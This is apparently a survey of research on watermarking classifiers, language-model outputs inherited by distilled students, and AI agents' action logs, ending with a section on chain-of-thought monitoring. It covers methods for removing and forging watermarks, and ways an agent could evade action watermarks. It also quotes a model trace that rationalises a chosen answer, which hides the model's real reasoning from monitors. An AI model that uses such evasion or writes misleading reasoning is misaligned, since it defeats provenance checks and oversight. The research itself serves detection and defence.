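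Xiao and colleagues propose using a whole invented class as the watermark instead. The owner collects pictures unrelated to the task, gives them all the same label, and later checks whether a suspect model still groups them together. After extraction and the new attack, copies still grouped 65% to 89% of these examples, compared with 7% to 15% for unmarked models. Accuracy was almost the same as before the attack. This is weak evidence about how much removing the watermark would reduce performance, because the attack targets altered pictures and this watermark doesn't contain any.

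Mei and colleagues repeatedly simulate a stolen copy of the owner's model, measure how much of the mark it has kept, and train the original so that the next copy keeps more. On CIFAR-10, real copies then kept 99.87% of the mark when the thief saw the probability of every class, and 97.56% when the thief saw only the chosen class. Deleting small weights reduced accuracy on the task before it weakened the mark. But when a smaller network learned from the true labels as well as the marked model's answers, its mark fell to 73.87%, while its accuracy was 90.18%, slightly higher than the marked model's 89.54%. An owner could still detect the weakened mark.

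None of the removal losses reported so far comes with a comparison that separates the effect of erasing the mark from the damage done by the removal method. Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*. They put one mark in a classifier's output scores and another in its internal features, then applied five removal methods to copies of the classifier. Four of the methods erased the mark in the scores and lowered accuracy by 12 to 19 points. The same methods lowered the accuracy of unmarked copies by as much, so the damage came from the methods themselves. Karim and colleagues conclude that their experiments show no loss intrinsic to erasing the mark.

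The mark in the features survived all five methods, but none of them retrained the part of the copy that the owner tests. Rotating the classifier's feature space hid this mark completely and left accuracy unchanged at 61.36%. Like the non-robust features of images, the marked features could be useful yet easy to change in the copy that the detector reads.

### A theorem with three outcomes

These failures might be faults of particular schemes, or some tasks might not allow any secure mark. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that every learnable classification task allows at least one of three things. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate that counts as doing the task well.

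- A watermark is a classifier with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, together with secret test inputs. Someone who trains a model from scratch by a suitable method gets at most $2\varepsilon$ of the test inputs wrong. A thief with limited computing power who starts from the marked classifier gets more than $2\varepsilon$ wrong, and cannot reliably tell the test inputs from ordinary ones.
- An adversarial defence is a classifier with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ and an alarm that ordinary inputs rarely set off. If an attacker with limited computing power finds inputs on which the classifier's error rate exceeds $7\varepsilon$, the alarm usually goes off.
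- A transferable attack is a method of producing inputs that look ordinary but on which every model within a certain computing budget has an error rate above $2\varepsilon$, even though that budget is enough to learn the task.

This kind of watermark identifies a thief by the mistakes the stolen classifier makes. The thief can't evade it by accepting lower accuracy, because more mistakes make detection more likely.

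The proof treats watermarking as a game between an owner, who picks a classifier and test inputs, and a thief, who tries to answer the test inputs correctly or to notice the test. Each side can choose any program up to a fixed size, so the number of strategies is finite and both sides have an optimal mix of them. If the thief does well enough, the thief's strategy can serve as a defence. The defender trains a classifier, runs the strategy on every batch of incoming inputs, and raises an alarm if it notices a test or often disagrees with the classifier. If the thief does badly, the owner has inputs that defeat thieves. Those inputs form a watermark if an independently trained model can answer them, and a transferable attack if no model within the budget can.

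The theorem does not guarantee an owner a watermark, since a task may allow only one of the other two. It also doesn't show which of the three exists for a task such as CIFAR-10, or how to build it in practice. More than one can exist, and the one the theorem guarantees may exist only for some input sizes.

When the theorem does guarantee a watermark, the guarantee is weak. If the owner can use programs of size $S$, the watermark resists only thieves whose programs are smaller than roughly

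$$\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\log S}$$

Ignoring constant factors, an owner who can perform $10^{12}$ operations is protected only against thieves who can perform well under a million operations. The formal version allows such a thief to pass the test with a probability of up to 19/24 (79%), while an independently trained model passes with a probability of at least 21/24 (87.5%). The marked classifier needs to reach the required accuracy with a probability of only 10/24 (42%).

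The outcome depends heavily on the task. If the correct labels follow a rule from a sufficiently simple family, a defence exists against every attacker, even one with unlimited computing power. Głuch and colleagues also construct simple tasks that allow a watermark, but the watermark works only against thieves with far less computing power than the owner.

Głuch and colleagues use encryption to construct a transferable attack. The inputs are points on a circle, a line through the centre separates the two classes, and half of the inputs arrive encrypted. The attacker encrypts points very close to the line, where mistakes are most likely, and nobody without the decryption key can tell that these points are unusual. A model with an overall error rate of 0.1% makes nearly all its mistakes close to the line, so with $\varepsilon = 1\%$ it gets about 10% of the attacker's encrypted points wrong.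 Encrypted points make up half of what the attacker sends, so the model's error rate on the attack is about 5%, more than the permitted 2%. Głuch and colleagues also prove that any task with a transferable attack must contain a similar kind of cryptographic hardness, so a task without it must have a watermark or a defence.

The entangled triggers of 2020 do not meet the theorem's definition of a watermark, because the filter that caught 99.93% of them also distinguished them from most ordinary inputs. A watermark that met the definition would still not stop the thieves in the experiments, who are short of labelled data rather than computing power. Lukas and colleagues estimated that training an ImageNet classifier from scratch cost about $43 in rented computing, not counting the labelling of 1.28 million pictures. The theorem limits only the size of the thief's program, and Głuch and colleagues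 leave the number of labelled examples to future work.

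## Marks that a student model inherits from its teacher

A developer can copy a language model by training another model on its answers, just as a thief can copy a classifier. Researchers call this distillation, and they call the original model the teacher and the copy the student. Pan and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. The companies can enforce this only if they can detect violations. The evasive agent here is a developer who wants the teacher's ability without the evidence of where it came from.

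### How the student picks up the mark

Distillation trains the student to predict each next token of the teacher's text. Suppose the teacher has a green-list watermark and has just written "the sky was". Without the watermark, it would choose "grey" and "overcast" equally often, but "grey" is on the green list, so it chooses "grey" 88% of the time. A student that learns to predict this text also learns to choose "grey" 88% of the time. The student's writing therefore contains more green tokens than chance would produce, and the teacher's owner can count them with the watermark key.

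Distortion-free watermarks can also pass to a student, because a provider uses one particular key rather than an average over all keys. With that key, the same preceding words favour the same continuations every time, and the student can learn this pattern.

How well the student learns the mark depends on how many preceding tokens determine the favoured words. Pan and colleagues had a teacher with 9 billion parameters write 200,000 question-and-answer pairs, trained the older model Llama-7B on them, and tested million-token samples of the student's text. The p-values below are the probability that text from a model not trained on marked text would show the mark at least as strongly. The window includes the chosen token as well as the preceding ones, so a window of one token means that the same words are favoured everywhere.

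| Window | Separate rules, for a vocabulary of 50,000 | Green list, p-value | SynthID-Text, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1 | $6\times10^{-25979}$ | $6\times10^{-4028}$ |
| 2 tokens | 50,000 | $5\times10^{-2537}$ | $6\times10^{-887}$ |
| 3 tokens | 2.5 billion | $2\times10^{-23}$ | 0.58 |
| 4 tokens | 125 trillion | 0.14 | 0.64 |

With a window of four tokens, neither mark is detectable. Pan and colleagues give two reasons. Rules that depend on fewer tokens are easier to learn, and with a longer window the student more often encounters combinations of tokens that were rare or absent in its training data. The student showed almost no preference for the marked words after combinations that each made up less than about one in 20,000 of those in the training text.

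Anthropic introduced a version of SynthID-Text as Claude's watermark to comply with the EU AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. The watermark depends on the few preceding words. If those words amount to two or more tokens, the results above suggest that the usual test would not find the mark in a student model's text.

### A better test for the same mark

A student can carry a mark that is too faint to detect by counting favoured tokens. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) looked for such a mark in the student's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained the same base model once on marked text and once on unmarked text from the same teacher. They then took the weight change from the marked text and subtracted the part that pointed in the same direction as the change from the unmarked text, leaving the part that learning the task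 does not explain.

A small shift of the marked student's weights along this remainder made the signal collapse, while much larger shifts along the task direction left it detectable. This suggests that the mark is largely separate from the student's mathematical ability, but does not prove it, because the experiment measured how detectable the mark was at each point and did not test how well the student could still do mathematics there.

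An owner usually sees only a suspect model's text, so Chang and colleagues built a detector that works from text alone:

1. A fixed, unmarked model reads the suspect's answers, and the detector computes how that model's weights would have to change to make those answers more likely.
2. The detector does the same with new text from the teacher, written under the real key and under many keys that the owner never used.
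3. It removes the components that text from unmarked models also produces.
4. It ranks the keys by how closely their changes match the suspect's.

With 999 unused keys, the real key ranks first by chance once in 1,000 tests of innocent models, so the false-positive rate is 0.1%. At that rate, the detector caught 79% of students with the shortest window tested and 45% with the longest, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the earlier token-counting method. The test covered 1,200 students, all of which had learned mathematical reasoning from the same teacher.

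Compressing the student or training it further with reinforcement learning left the mark detectable. More training on unmarked text made the mark harder to detect from the student's outputs, although someone with access to the weights could still find it. A developer might do any of these things without trying to remove the mark, so the results are weaker evidence about a developer who knows about the mark and does try.

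### Removing an inherited mark

Pan and colleagues tested deliberate removal of the watermark under six watermark settings. One method corrected the finished student, and another rewrote the teacher's text before training. Both brought the p-values above 0.01 in every setting, but their effects on performance were very different. The scores below are averages over the six settings.

| Benchmark | Before distillation | Ordinary student | Corrected student | Student trained on rewritten text |
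|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 41.8% | 45.1% | 45.2% | 41.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 34.1% | 41.5% | 43.4% | 39.4% |
| MT-Bench (open-ended tasks, out of 10) | 2.64 | 4.10 | 4.02 | 2.71 |

The corrected student kept about 94% of its MT-Bench gain from distillation and lost nothing on the other two benchmarks. Rewriting removed nearly all of the gain on MT-Bench and all of it on ARC. Much of that loss came from using a rewriting model weaker than the teacher. Paraphrasing that did not target the watermark also lowered the average MT-Bench score, to 3.16.

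The correction did not always remove all of the mark. For a green list with a window of two tokens, the corrected student's p-value was 0.099 for 10,000 tokens of text, 0.034 for 20,000 and 0.012 for 30,000. A faint mark behaves this way because its z-score grows with the square root of the amount of text. If the trend continued, 100,000 tokens would give a p-value of about 2 in 100,000. With a window of three tokens, however, the p-value rose from $2\times10^{-23}$ to 0.86 on a million tokens, so nothing detectable remained. Removing the mark in that setting did very little harm to the student's performance. Its ARC score fell from 47.8% to 46.4%, its TruthfulQA score rose from 44.6% to 46.3%, and its MT-Bench score fell from 4.11 to 3.99.

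Pan and colleagues explain this by comparing what the student learned from the watermark with what it learned from the content. They took 1,000 passages ending in "the" and measured how training changed the student's predictions for the next word. The changes due to ordinary learning differed greatly from passage to passage, because the right word after "the" depends on everything before it. The changes due to the watermark were nearly the same in every passage, because with a window of two tokens, the watermark's preference for certain next words depends only on "the".

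A short window makes the mark simple enough for the student to learn, but also keeps it separate from the student's knowledge. Lengthening the window would tie the mark more closely to the context, but the student would then hardly learn it.

Students also learn no better from marked text than from unmarked text, so the developer needs the teacher's text but not the mark in it. In *TextSeal* (2026), students inherited all three tested watermarks from reasoning traces, the written steps a model produces before its answer. These students improved by 10% to 15% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and did about as well as a student trained on unmarked traces.

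An inherited mark can fade without any attempt to remove it. When Pan and colleagues combined text from two teachers with opposite green lists, the p-value for detecting each mark rose from $4\times10^{-28}$ to at least 0.28. With more teachers and random keys, detection became harder while MT-Bench scores stayed stable. All these experiments used one type of teacher and two small students, so they don't show how well the results hold for the largest models.

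### Choosing tokens for their effect on a student

A green list gives every green token the same bonus, whether or not a student is likely to learn from it. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses tokens by how much they should strengthen the mark in a student. The owner doesn't know which model a developer will train, so the method uses a small proxy model in its place.

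At each step, the method estimates how training the proxy on a given token would change the proxy's total probability of choosing green tokens. With the simplifying assumption that training can adjust each token's score independently, the estimate for token $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(g_t - L)$$

where $q_t$ is the proxy's probability for the token, $g_t$ is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red, and $L$ is the total probability of all green tokens. The method multiplies this estimate by a constant $\lambda$ and adds the result to the teacher's score for the token.

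Compared with an ordinary green list, the new method puts more of the mark where there is a real choice of token and does less damage elsewhere. Suppose the teacher and the proxy give the same probabilities, $\lambda$ is 140, and the green list's bonus $\delta$ is 6. If "grey" is green, "overcast" is red and each has a probability of 0.5, both methods pick "grey" more than 99% of the time. But suppose the text so far is "Barack", the red token "Obama" has a probability of 0.99, and one green alternative has the remaining 0.01. The green list then picks "Obama" only about 20% of the time, while the new method picks it about 86% of the time because its estimates are close to zero when the proxy is nearly certain.

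On GSM8K, with the teacher's accuracy held equal, the p-value was 0.09 with the green list and 0.01 with the new method. Xu and colleagues also ran 100 trials with the settings in the example, where the teacher's accuracy was 67% with the new method and 66% with the green list. The student was a different model from the proxy, and the detector had access only to the student's outputs. With no false positives among 100 unmarked students, the detector identified 55% of the students marked with the new method and 24% of those marked with the green list.

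The improvement is clear, but the teacher's users still get far fewer correct answers. The teacher solved about 80% of the problems at a weaker setting, compared with 67% here. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only responses to requests that look like an attempt to copy the model. The student may then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked text, and the mark it inherits weakens as the share of marked text falls.

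The method makes the mark easier for the student to learn but no more useful to it. Xu and colleagues tried several ways of training the student but did not test deliberate removal of the mark. Their mark is still a preference for certain words given the two preceding tokens, so Pan and colleagues' explanation for their students' unchanged scores probably applies here too.

### What a student does need

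A developer can discard the teacher's word preferences, but discarding its reasoning affects the student much more. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) trained students on a teacher's original reasoning traces, on rewritten traces, and on the final answers alone. They had a larger model rewrite the traces and told it to keep the logic but use obscure, dense and technical language.

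| Problems | Student | Clean traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama, 1 billion parameters | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| GSM8K | Llama, 3 billion | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| GSM8K | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| MATH (harder problems) | Llama, 1 billion | 8.2% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| MATH | Llama, 3 billion | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| MATH | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

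Rewriting raised the accuracy of the teacher's answers on GSM8K from 88.8% to 91.6%, because the larger model corrected some of the mistakes.

The difficult vocabulary alone does not explain the students' losses. When Ma and colleagues asked the teacher to solve the problems in that style from the start, students trained on its solutions scored within three percentage points of those trained on clean traces. A model that rewrites a finished solution already has the answer, so it may not give the steps in an order that a student could use to find the answer.

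In an experiment that fits this explanation, Ding, Cui and colleagues removed remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait" from reasoning traces and put each intermediate conclusion before the steps that led to it (*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, 2025). Most readers in their survey found the new version about as informative as the original. But a student with 32 billion parameters scored 46.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, when trained on the new version, compared with 54.2% when trained on the original. A reader can check the steps after seeing the conclusion, but a model that learns to write in this order has to produce the conclusion before it has worked through the steps.

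The fall from 57.7% to 5.2% in the table comes from training without the reasoning, not from removing a mark from it. Removing a mark would cause the same loss only if every useful version of the reasoning contained it. The answer-only score also understates what a developer could achieve without the original reasoning. Training on answers alone teaches a student to answer without working through the problem, which may suppress an ability it already had. In *TextSeal*, a different model with 3 billion parameters solved 64.5% of GSM8K problems before any distillation. Chang and colleagues also cite work in which developers expanded answers and short summaries into artificial reasoning traces and recovered much of the benefit of the original traces. Hiding the reasoning therefore gives less protection than the table suggests.

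### Detecting a copy without spoiling it

Rewriting traces to make students worse is meant to prevent learning, and it gives the owner no evidence that somebody trained on them. A mark used for detection, by contrast, is most useful if the student learns normally and inherits it. Ma and colleagues therefore tested a separate kind of rewriting that leaves the reasoning intact but inserts a meaningless equation between two arbitrary strings into 10% of the traces. The owner later gives a suspect model the first string and checks whether it continues with the second.

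With five test prompts, this method identified the marked student in every trial for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, in 98% of trials for the Qwen student and in 55% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama. With 20 prompts, the rate for the 3-billion-parameter Llama rose to 99%. The only false alarms were for the largest student, in 2% of trials with 20 prompts. An ordinary green list never identified either Llama student, although 20 short answers contain little text for a statistical test.

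Ma and colleagues also tried three ways of cleaning the marked traces. All three lowered the students' accuracy and left the mark detectable, and paraphrasing made it more detectable. The experiments do not support their conclusion that any cleaning strong enough to weaken the mark also destroys the reasoning. No solution needs the inserted equation, and 90% of the traces never contained it. The students lost accuracy because the cleaning methods damaged useful text along with the mark. The mark is protected because the developer does not know what to look for, as with a watermark whose key is secret.

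A student can also acquire a mark without ever seeing the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scores the student's answers numerically, and the student learns from the scores. The student still acquires a detectable mark, both in the form its answers take and in how it solves problems. The mark remained detectable after further training, while targeted removal weakened it more.

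### Damage to the reasoning that users read

Honest users receive the same altered traces as a developer who wants to copy the model. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined Antidistillation Sampling, an earlier method that changes the teacher's choice of tokens to make its traces less useful for training. They found cases where the final answer was right but the reasoning was incoherent, contained meaningless fragments or switched to another language. They call this "anti-distillation hacking", and a benchmark that checks only final answers would miss it.

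The new method trains a small addition to the teacher and penalizes it for moving too far from the teacher's normal writing. An automated judge rated the method's GSM8K traces as more fluent than those from Antidistillation Sampling. In a blind check of 50 traces from each method, 36 from the new method and 31 from Antidistillation Sampling contained strictly valid reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

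Strong protection also made the teacher's answers worse. When the new method left the teacher with 89.7% accuracy on GSM8K, a student trained on the teacher's traces reached 55.5%. Lowering the student's accuracy to 34.2% required lowering the teacher's to 65.1%. At that setting, a student whose developer had filtered out the strangest traces still reached 44.6%.

Ma and colleagues' trace rewriting kept the answers accurate, but it used an instruction to produce reasoning that non-specialists would find unclear. A language model rated the rewritten traces 3.73 out of 5 for readability, compared with 3.96 for the originals. That small difference is weak evidence about whether a pupil trying to learn from the steps could still follow them.

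## Watermarks in an agent's choice of actions

A student model inherits its teacher's watermark in its choice of words, but an AI agent that books flights or repairs software may leave no text to test. The remaining record is usually a log of the tools it called and the results they returned. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms, 82.8% of which showed only the agent's actions, not its reasoning. Several designs from 2026 therefore put the watermark in the actions.

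### A keyed choice between equally good actions

Suppose an agent has to read two files before it edits either, and the order makes no difference. A secret key can determine which file the agent should favour reading first. Afterward, a verifier with the key uses the log to work out the favoured action at each step and count how often the agent took it.

Take a log of 40 steps with two equally good actions at each, in which the agent took the favoured action 30 times. An agent without the key would do so 20 times on average. The probability that it would do so at least 30 times is

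$$\sum_{k=30}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\frac{1}{2^{40}} \approx 0.0011$$

or about 1 in 900. If a remover replaced half of the 40 choices with coin flips, the expected count would fall to 25, which an unmarked agent reaches 7.7% of the time. Replacing all 40 would erase the mark without harming the task.

Most real choices are less even, so a bias toward the favoured action makes the agent take worse actions. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that small deviations can add up over a long task. If each biased choice had a 1% chance of ruining the task, 50 of them would ruin it about 40% of the time. In *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a bias similar to the green list lowered the agent's success rate by up to 8.1 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores.

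Both teams avoid this loss by making the keyed choice distortion-free. In the scheme of Gao and colleagues, the agent gives each possible action $b$ a probability $P(b)$, and the key gives it a number $r_b$ between 0 and 1. The agent takes the action with the largest value of

$$r_b^{\,1/P(b)}$$

The chosen action therefore tends to have a high $r_b$. The detector recomputes $r_b$ and scores the step as $-\ln(1-r_b)$, which averages 1 for an unmarked agent. For a marked agent, the average is 1.5 if two actions are equally likely and 1 if only one action is possible. Gao and colleagues prove that this average is at least $1+H/2$, where $H$ is the entropy of the choice in natural logarithms.

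On ToolBench, where agents answer requests by calling online services, a task contained only about 1.4 decisions with more than one possible action, compared with 23 to 25 on ALFWorld. A detector therefore has to combine many ToolBench tasks to decide whether a watermark is present.

### Extra actions in training logs

*Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (Meng, Gong and colleagues, February 2026) describes a way to protect logs that other developers may use as training data. The owner inserts an extra action, called a hook, into 5% of the logs and adds a phrase such as "It is an interesting question" to the matching prompts. One hook lists a newly created file to confirm that it exists. An agent trained on these logs performs the hook more often when the phrase appears, so the owner tests a suspect agent with and without the phrase.

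The hooks had little effect on the trained agents' performance. For a model with 7 billion parameters, adding the mark changed success rates on mathematics, web search and software repair by at most 1.3 points. The largest drop for any model was 3.5 points.

The mark also survived when a language model reduced each action to a one-sentence summary. Paraphrasing the training logs weakened the mark in some cases but not others. For the file check in software repair, the detection AUC fell from 94.2% to 56.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the trained agent's success rate fell from 12.7% to 10.3%. For one of the mathematics hooks, paraphrasing lowered the success rate from 75.3% to 51.6% without weakening the mark. Much of the lost performance must therefore come from poor paraphrasing, not from removing the mark.

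### Patterns over successive actions

An and colleagues' design, from May, ties the mark to short sequences of actions. The key and the three preceding actions determine eight small subsets of the possible next actions, and the more of these subsets an action belongs to, the larger its bonus. The largest bonus is as strong as the one a green list gives at $\delta = 2$.

The detector counts matches in every run of four actions, wherever it occurs in the log. Deleting one record therefore disrupts at most four of these runs, whereas a key based on step numbers is misaligned with every action after the first deletion. The detector repeats the count with 1,000 random keys. The real key scored higher than all of them in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. Detection declined gradually as the researchers deleted up to half of the actions at random, but they left substitution and rewording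 to future work.

It is less clear how much the watermark reduces the agent's performance. An and colleagues conclude that agents remain useful, but the experiments they describe measure detection, not task success. One reason to doubt this conclusion is that their settings raise every action's probability to at least 0.2 before adding the bonus. Suppose an agent gives the right action a probability of 0.97 and three wrong ones 0.01 each. The weights become 0.97, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the agent takes the right action only 62% of the time even before the key has any effect.

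### Clusters of similar actions

Renaming a tool in the log defeats a watermark that depends on exact actions, because the detector no longer recognises the tool. To address this, *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) adapts semantic text watermarking from sentences to actions. An encoder groups similar actions into clusters, and the key and the preceding action's cluster determine which clusters the watermark favours next. A renamed or reworded action usually stays in its cluster.

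The table shows the share of marked logs detected at a 1% false-positive rate, as a range across five models. Each test combined 20 ToolBench tasks or three ALFWorld episodes.

| Change to the log | ToolBench, exact actions | ToolBench, clusters | ALFWorld, exact actions | ALFWorld, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 71–84% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Rewriting | 5–17% | 49–66% | 0–1% | 92–97% |
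| Deleting 30% of steps | 81–93% | 45–59% | 90–94% | 65–79% |
| Both | 3–8% | 21–34% | 0–1% | 48–56% |

Clusters help greatly against rewriting but do worse against deletion alone. The ALFWorld result under rewriting also depends on the encoder and the number of clusters, with detection ranging from 36% to 96% in other settings.

The clusters also reduce capacity, the number of bits that the choice at each step can carry. An agent's choice between two weather services in the same cluster, for example, no longer carries any of the mark. On ToolBench, clustering kept 41.9% to 50.1% of the capacity per step. Ji and colleagues calculate that embedding a 128-bit owner identifier would take at least 422 steps at a typical capacity.

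This loss may be avoidable. In a separate comparison, Ji and colleagues let the detector match each renamed tool to the most similar original before testing an exact-action mark. Detection under rewriting rose from 5.3% to 99.3%. An owner with a list of the original tools might therefore keep the full capacity and undo the renaming at detection.

The watermarked agent took the action that the unwatermarked agent would have preferred at 72% to 83% of steps on ToolBench and 56% to 70% on ALFWorld. These figures don't show how many tasks the watermark would cause the agent to fail, because a different action is not always worse and Ji and colleagues did not connect the ToolBench agents to working tools.

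### Actions the task does not need

A hook is easy to remove in principle because the task succeeded without it. Meng and colleagues insert hooks into a finished log and keep all the original actions, so deleting only the hooks restores the original log.

The hooks are hard to find. In the most successful attempt, a language model looked for actions that did not fit their surroundings. It flagged 62.1% of the hooks, but also 17.0% of the ordinary actions. An agent trained without the flagged actions solved 69.6% of the mathematics problems instead of 75.3%, and the owner could still detect the mark with an AUC of 82.8%. The deleted ordinary actions probably explain most of the lost performance. As with the meaningless equations in reasoning traces, the mark is hard to remove because the remover does not know what to delete.

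An action that the task requires is much harder to drop, because an agent that leaves it out fails the task. For example, an agent has to change a faulty file to repair it. But every agent that repairs the file has to do this, so the change doesn't show which agent did the work. A watermark key can only influence the choices that the task leaves open, such as what else the agent reads and in which order.

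*TrajMark* (2026) places an owner's mark in a coding agent's ordinary file reads without adding actions, so someone trying to remove the mark has no extra steps to look for. When half the log was randomly corrupted, the detector still identified the right owner in at least 79.1% of trials. A fuller version that also reveals tampering added about seven visible actions per log for one of the three agents tested. Across all three, agents using this version solved 26.9% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 26.3% without a mark, so they could evidently do as well without the extra actions.

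### Editing the log or acting differently

Someone can try to remove a watermark by changing the record of a task after it is finished, or the agent can do so by choosing different actions while it works. Only choosing different actions changes the outcome of the task, but nearly all the experiments test changes to the record.

Gao and colleagues consider a reseller who offers another company's agent as its own. The reseller can edit the log but cannot rerun the task. When a language model replaced every logged action with another plausible one, the watermark's z-score fell from 11.34 to −3.51. It became negative because the replacements were actions that the agent had passed over when choosing with the key.

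The scheme has a second mark in the number of records that follow each decision. Replacing actions does not change that number, so this mark's z-score stayed at 14.34, but deleting records destroys it. Erasing both marks takes many edits. If a log has $m$ decisions with an entropy of at least $h$ each, a reseller who wants to bring the first mark's expected z-score down to $\theta$ has to corrupt at least

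$$\frac{h}{2+h}\,m-\theta\sqrt{m}$$

of them, unless the reseller can tell which ones carry the most evidence. For 1,000 choices between two equally likely actions and a threshold of 1.645, that is about 205.

Gao and colleagues conclude that erasing both marks corrupts the product. This is true for customers who need an accurate log, but a customer who wanted a flight still has the booking even if the log has been edited. The reseller's main risk is that somebody compares the edited log with the provider's own record of what the agent did.

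None of these experiments measures how well an agent performs if it avoids the mark by acting differently. Ji and colleagues exclude changes to another type of action, and An and colleagues only delete records. Meng and colleagues measure success after removing the mark, but only for a new agent trained on the cleaned logs.

Comparisons with unmarked agents suggest that an agent could evade a watermark without losing performance. With the scheme of Gao and colleagues, marked and unmarked agents succeed about equally often, so an agent that could ignore the key would lose almost nothing. Where a biased watermark lowers the success rate by 8.1 points, an agent would do better by ignoring it. A designer who keeps the watermark from hurting performance also removes the performance penalty for evading it.

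Whether an agent could ignore the key depends on whether it makes the final choice of action itself. In several designs, the agent reports a probability for each action, and a separate program uses the key to choose among them. The agent can't override that choice, but the probabilities it reports limit how much the key can influence it. If the agent reported complete certainty in one action at every step, the key would have nothing to choose between, and the actions would carry no watermark.

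In *LoRo-Mark*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the watermark appear only when the owner sends a test request with a hidden authentication code, which nobody can feasibly forge without the key. Ordinary tasks therefore run exactly as before. The researchers assume the attacker is a reseller who can change only what customers see. Someone who controlled the agent's software could delete the part that answers test requests without affecting any other task.

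### Forging another agent's mark

A forger tries to produce a log that carries somebody else's watermark, which could get an honest vendor blamed for a fraudulent purchase that its agent never made. A watermark that is hard to remove can still be easy to forge, because anyone who sees enough logs can learn which actions the key makes more likely in each situation.

In *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated forger on ALFWorld. The forger studied 200 watermarked logs, then changed the actions in 50 unmarked logs to match. The researchers varied only the information they combined with the secret key at each step.

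| Information combined with the key | Genuine logs detected | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Step number and recent actions | 48 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| Three preceding actions | 47 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Type of recent observations | 45 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Type of recent observations and a new session number | 44 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

The third version sorts observations into four types and uses the types of the last three observations, which gives only 64 combinations after the first steps. Rewording an observation rarely changes its type, but each combination recurs so often that the forger soon learns which actions the key favours. A new session number for each task changes the favoured actions, so what the forger learned from earlier tasks no longer applies.

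However, the session number adds a new way to remove the watermark. When Rahaman and colleagues deleted or replaced the number in the log, the detector found none of the 50 ALFWorld marks. The verifier therefore needs its own trustworthy record of the sessions. Renaming the actions also erased every mark, while replacing 30% of the actions reduced the number of logs with a detected mark from 46 to 28. Rahaman and colleagues do not claim that the marked agent completes as many tasks as an unmarked one.

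Ji and colleagues found that a forger could imitate a simple version of their cluster mark every time after seeing a single log. When the secret key also determined how actions were grouped, forgeries succeeded 1.2% of the time in their main ToolBench setting, about the rate of false alarms. But even without the key, a forger can copy pairs of successive actions from genuine logs and chain them into a new sequence. The detector accepted 76% to 98% of these forgeries, compared with 88% to 98% of the owner's genuine logs. A forger who only needs a convincing log does not have to carry out the sequence, and Ji and colleagues did not test whether an agent could.

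## Written reasoning that a model needs to solve the task

An agent that avoids a watermark in its choice of actions probably loses little performance. It may lose more by giving up its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem. This text is an inherent trace that a monitor, usually another language model, can read for signs of misconduct. The monitor's success depends on how much of its work the model has to write down and whether the misconduct appears in that part.

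### Why long calculations have to pass through text

The main reason to expect such a trace is the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a transformer is a stack of layers and sends information up through the whole stack once for every token it writes, which is called a forward pass. At each layer, the model can also read what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. Information can therefore move up the stack and forward through the text, but a result from the top can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and reads that token in the next pass.

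If a model has 60 layers and each step of a calculation takes two of them, one forward pass can do at most 30 steps in a row. A calculation of 100 steps, each depending on the one before, takes at least four passes, so the model has to write at least three tokens before it can answer. In practice it will probably need many more, because a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 16 bits back to the first layer.

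Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer must use its written reasoning as working memory, and that by default people can understand this text. The second claim depends on how developers train models, because the architecture would also allow tokens to have meanings that nobody else can decode. A model first learns from human writing and tends to go on using words as people do, but later training can weaken this tendency. Rewarding only correct final answers may make the text less readable, and rewarding reasoning that looks good may make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

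Readable text can also be incomplete. The argument shows that some of the reasoning on a hard task must pass through the text, but the incriminating part might not. It also applies only to models that carry their reasoning from one step to the next in words. Researchers have experimented with designs that pass internal numbers instead, and such a model might not need to write anything down.

### Reasoning that comes after the answer

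Models often write out their reasoning when they don't have to, and Korbak and colleagues distinguish this tendency from necessity. If the model could have reached its answer in a single forward pass, the text may be a rationalization of an answer it already had. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) quotes a trace in which Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the answer should be A and then writes "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." A monitor that saw only the argument for D would have little evidence of why the model chose it.

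In 2025, Emmons and colleagues proposed that earlier failures of monitoring occurred because the models could do the tasks without written reasoning. When a task requires written reasoning, they argued, the text is part of the computation and a monitor can rely on it. In tests that year, models lost accuracy when they hid their reasoning on hard tasks.

### Measuring what a monitor can learn

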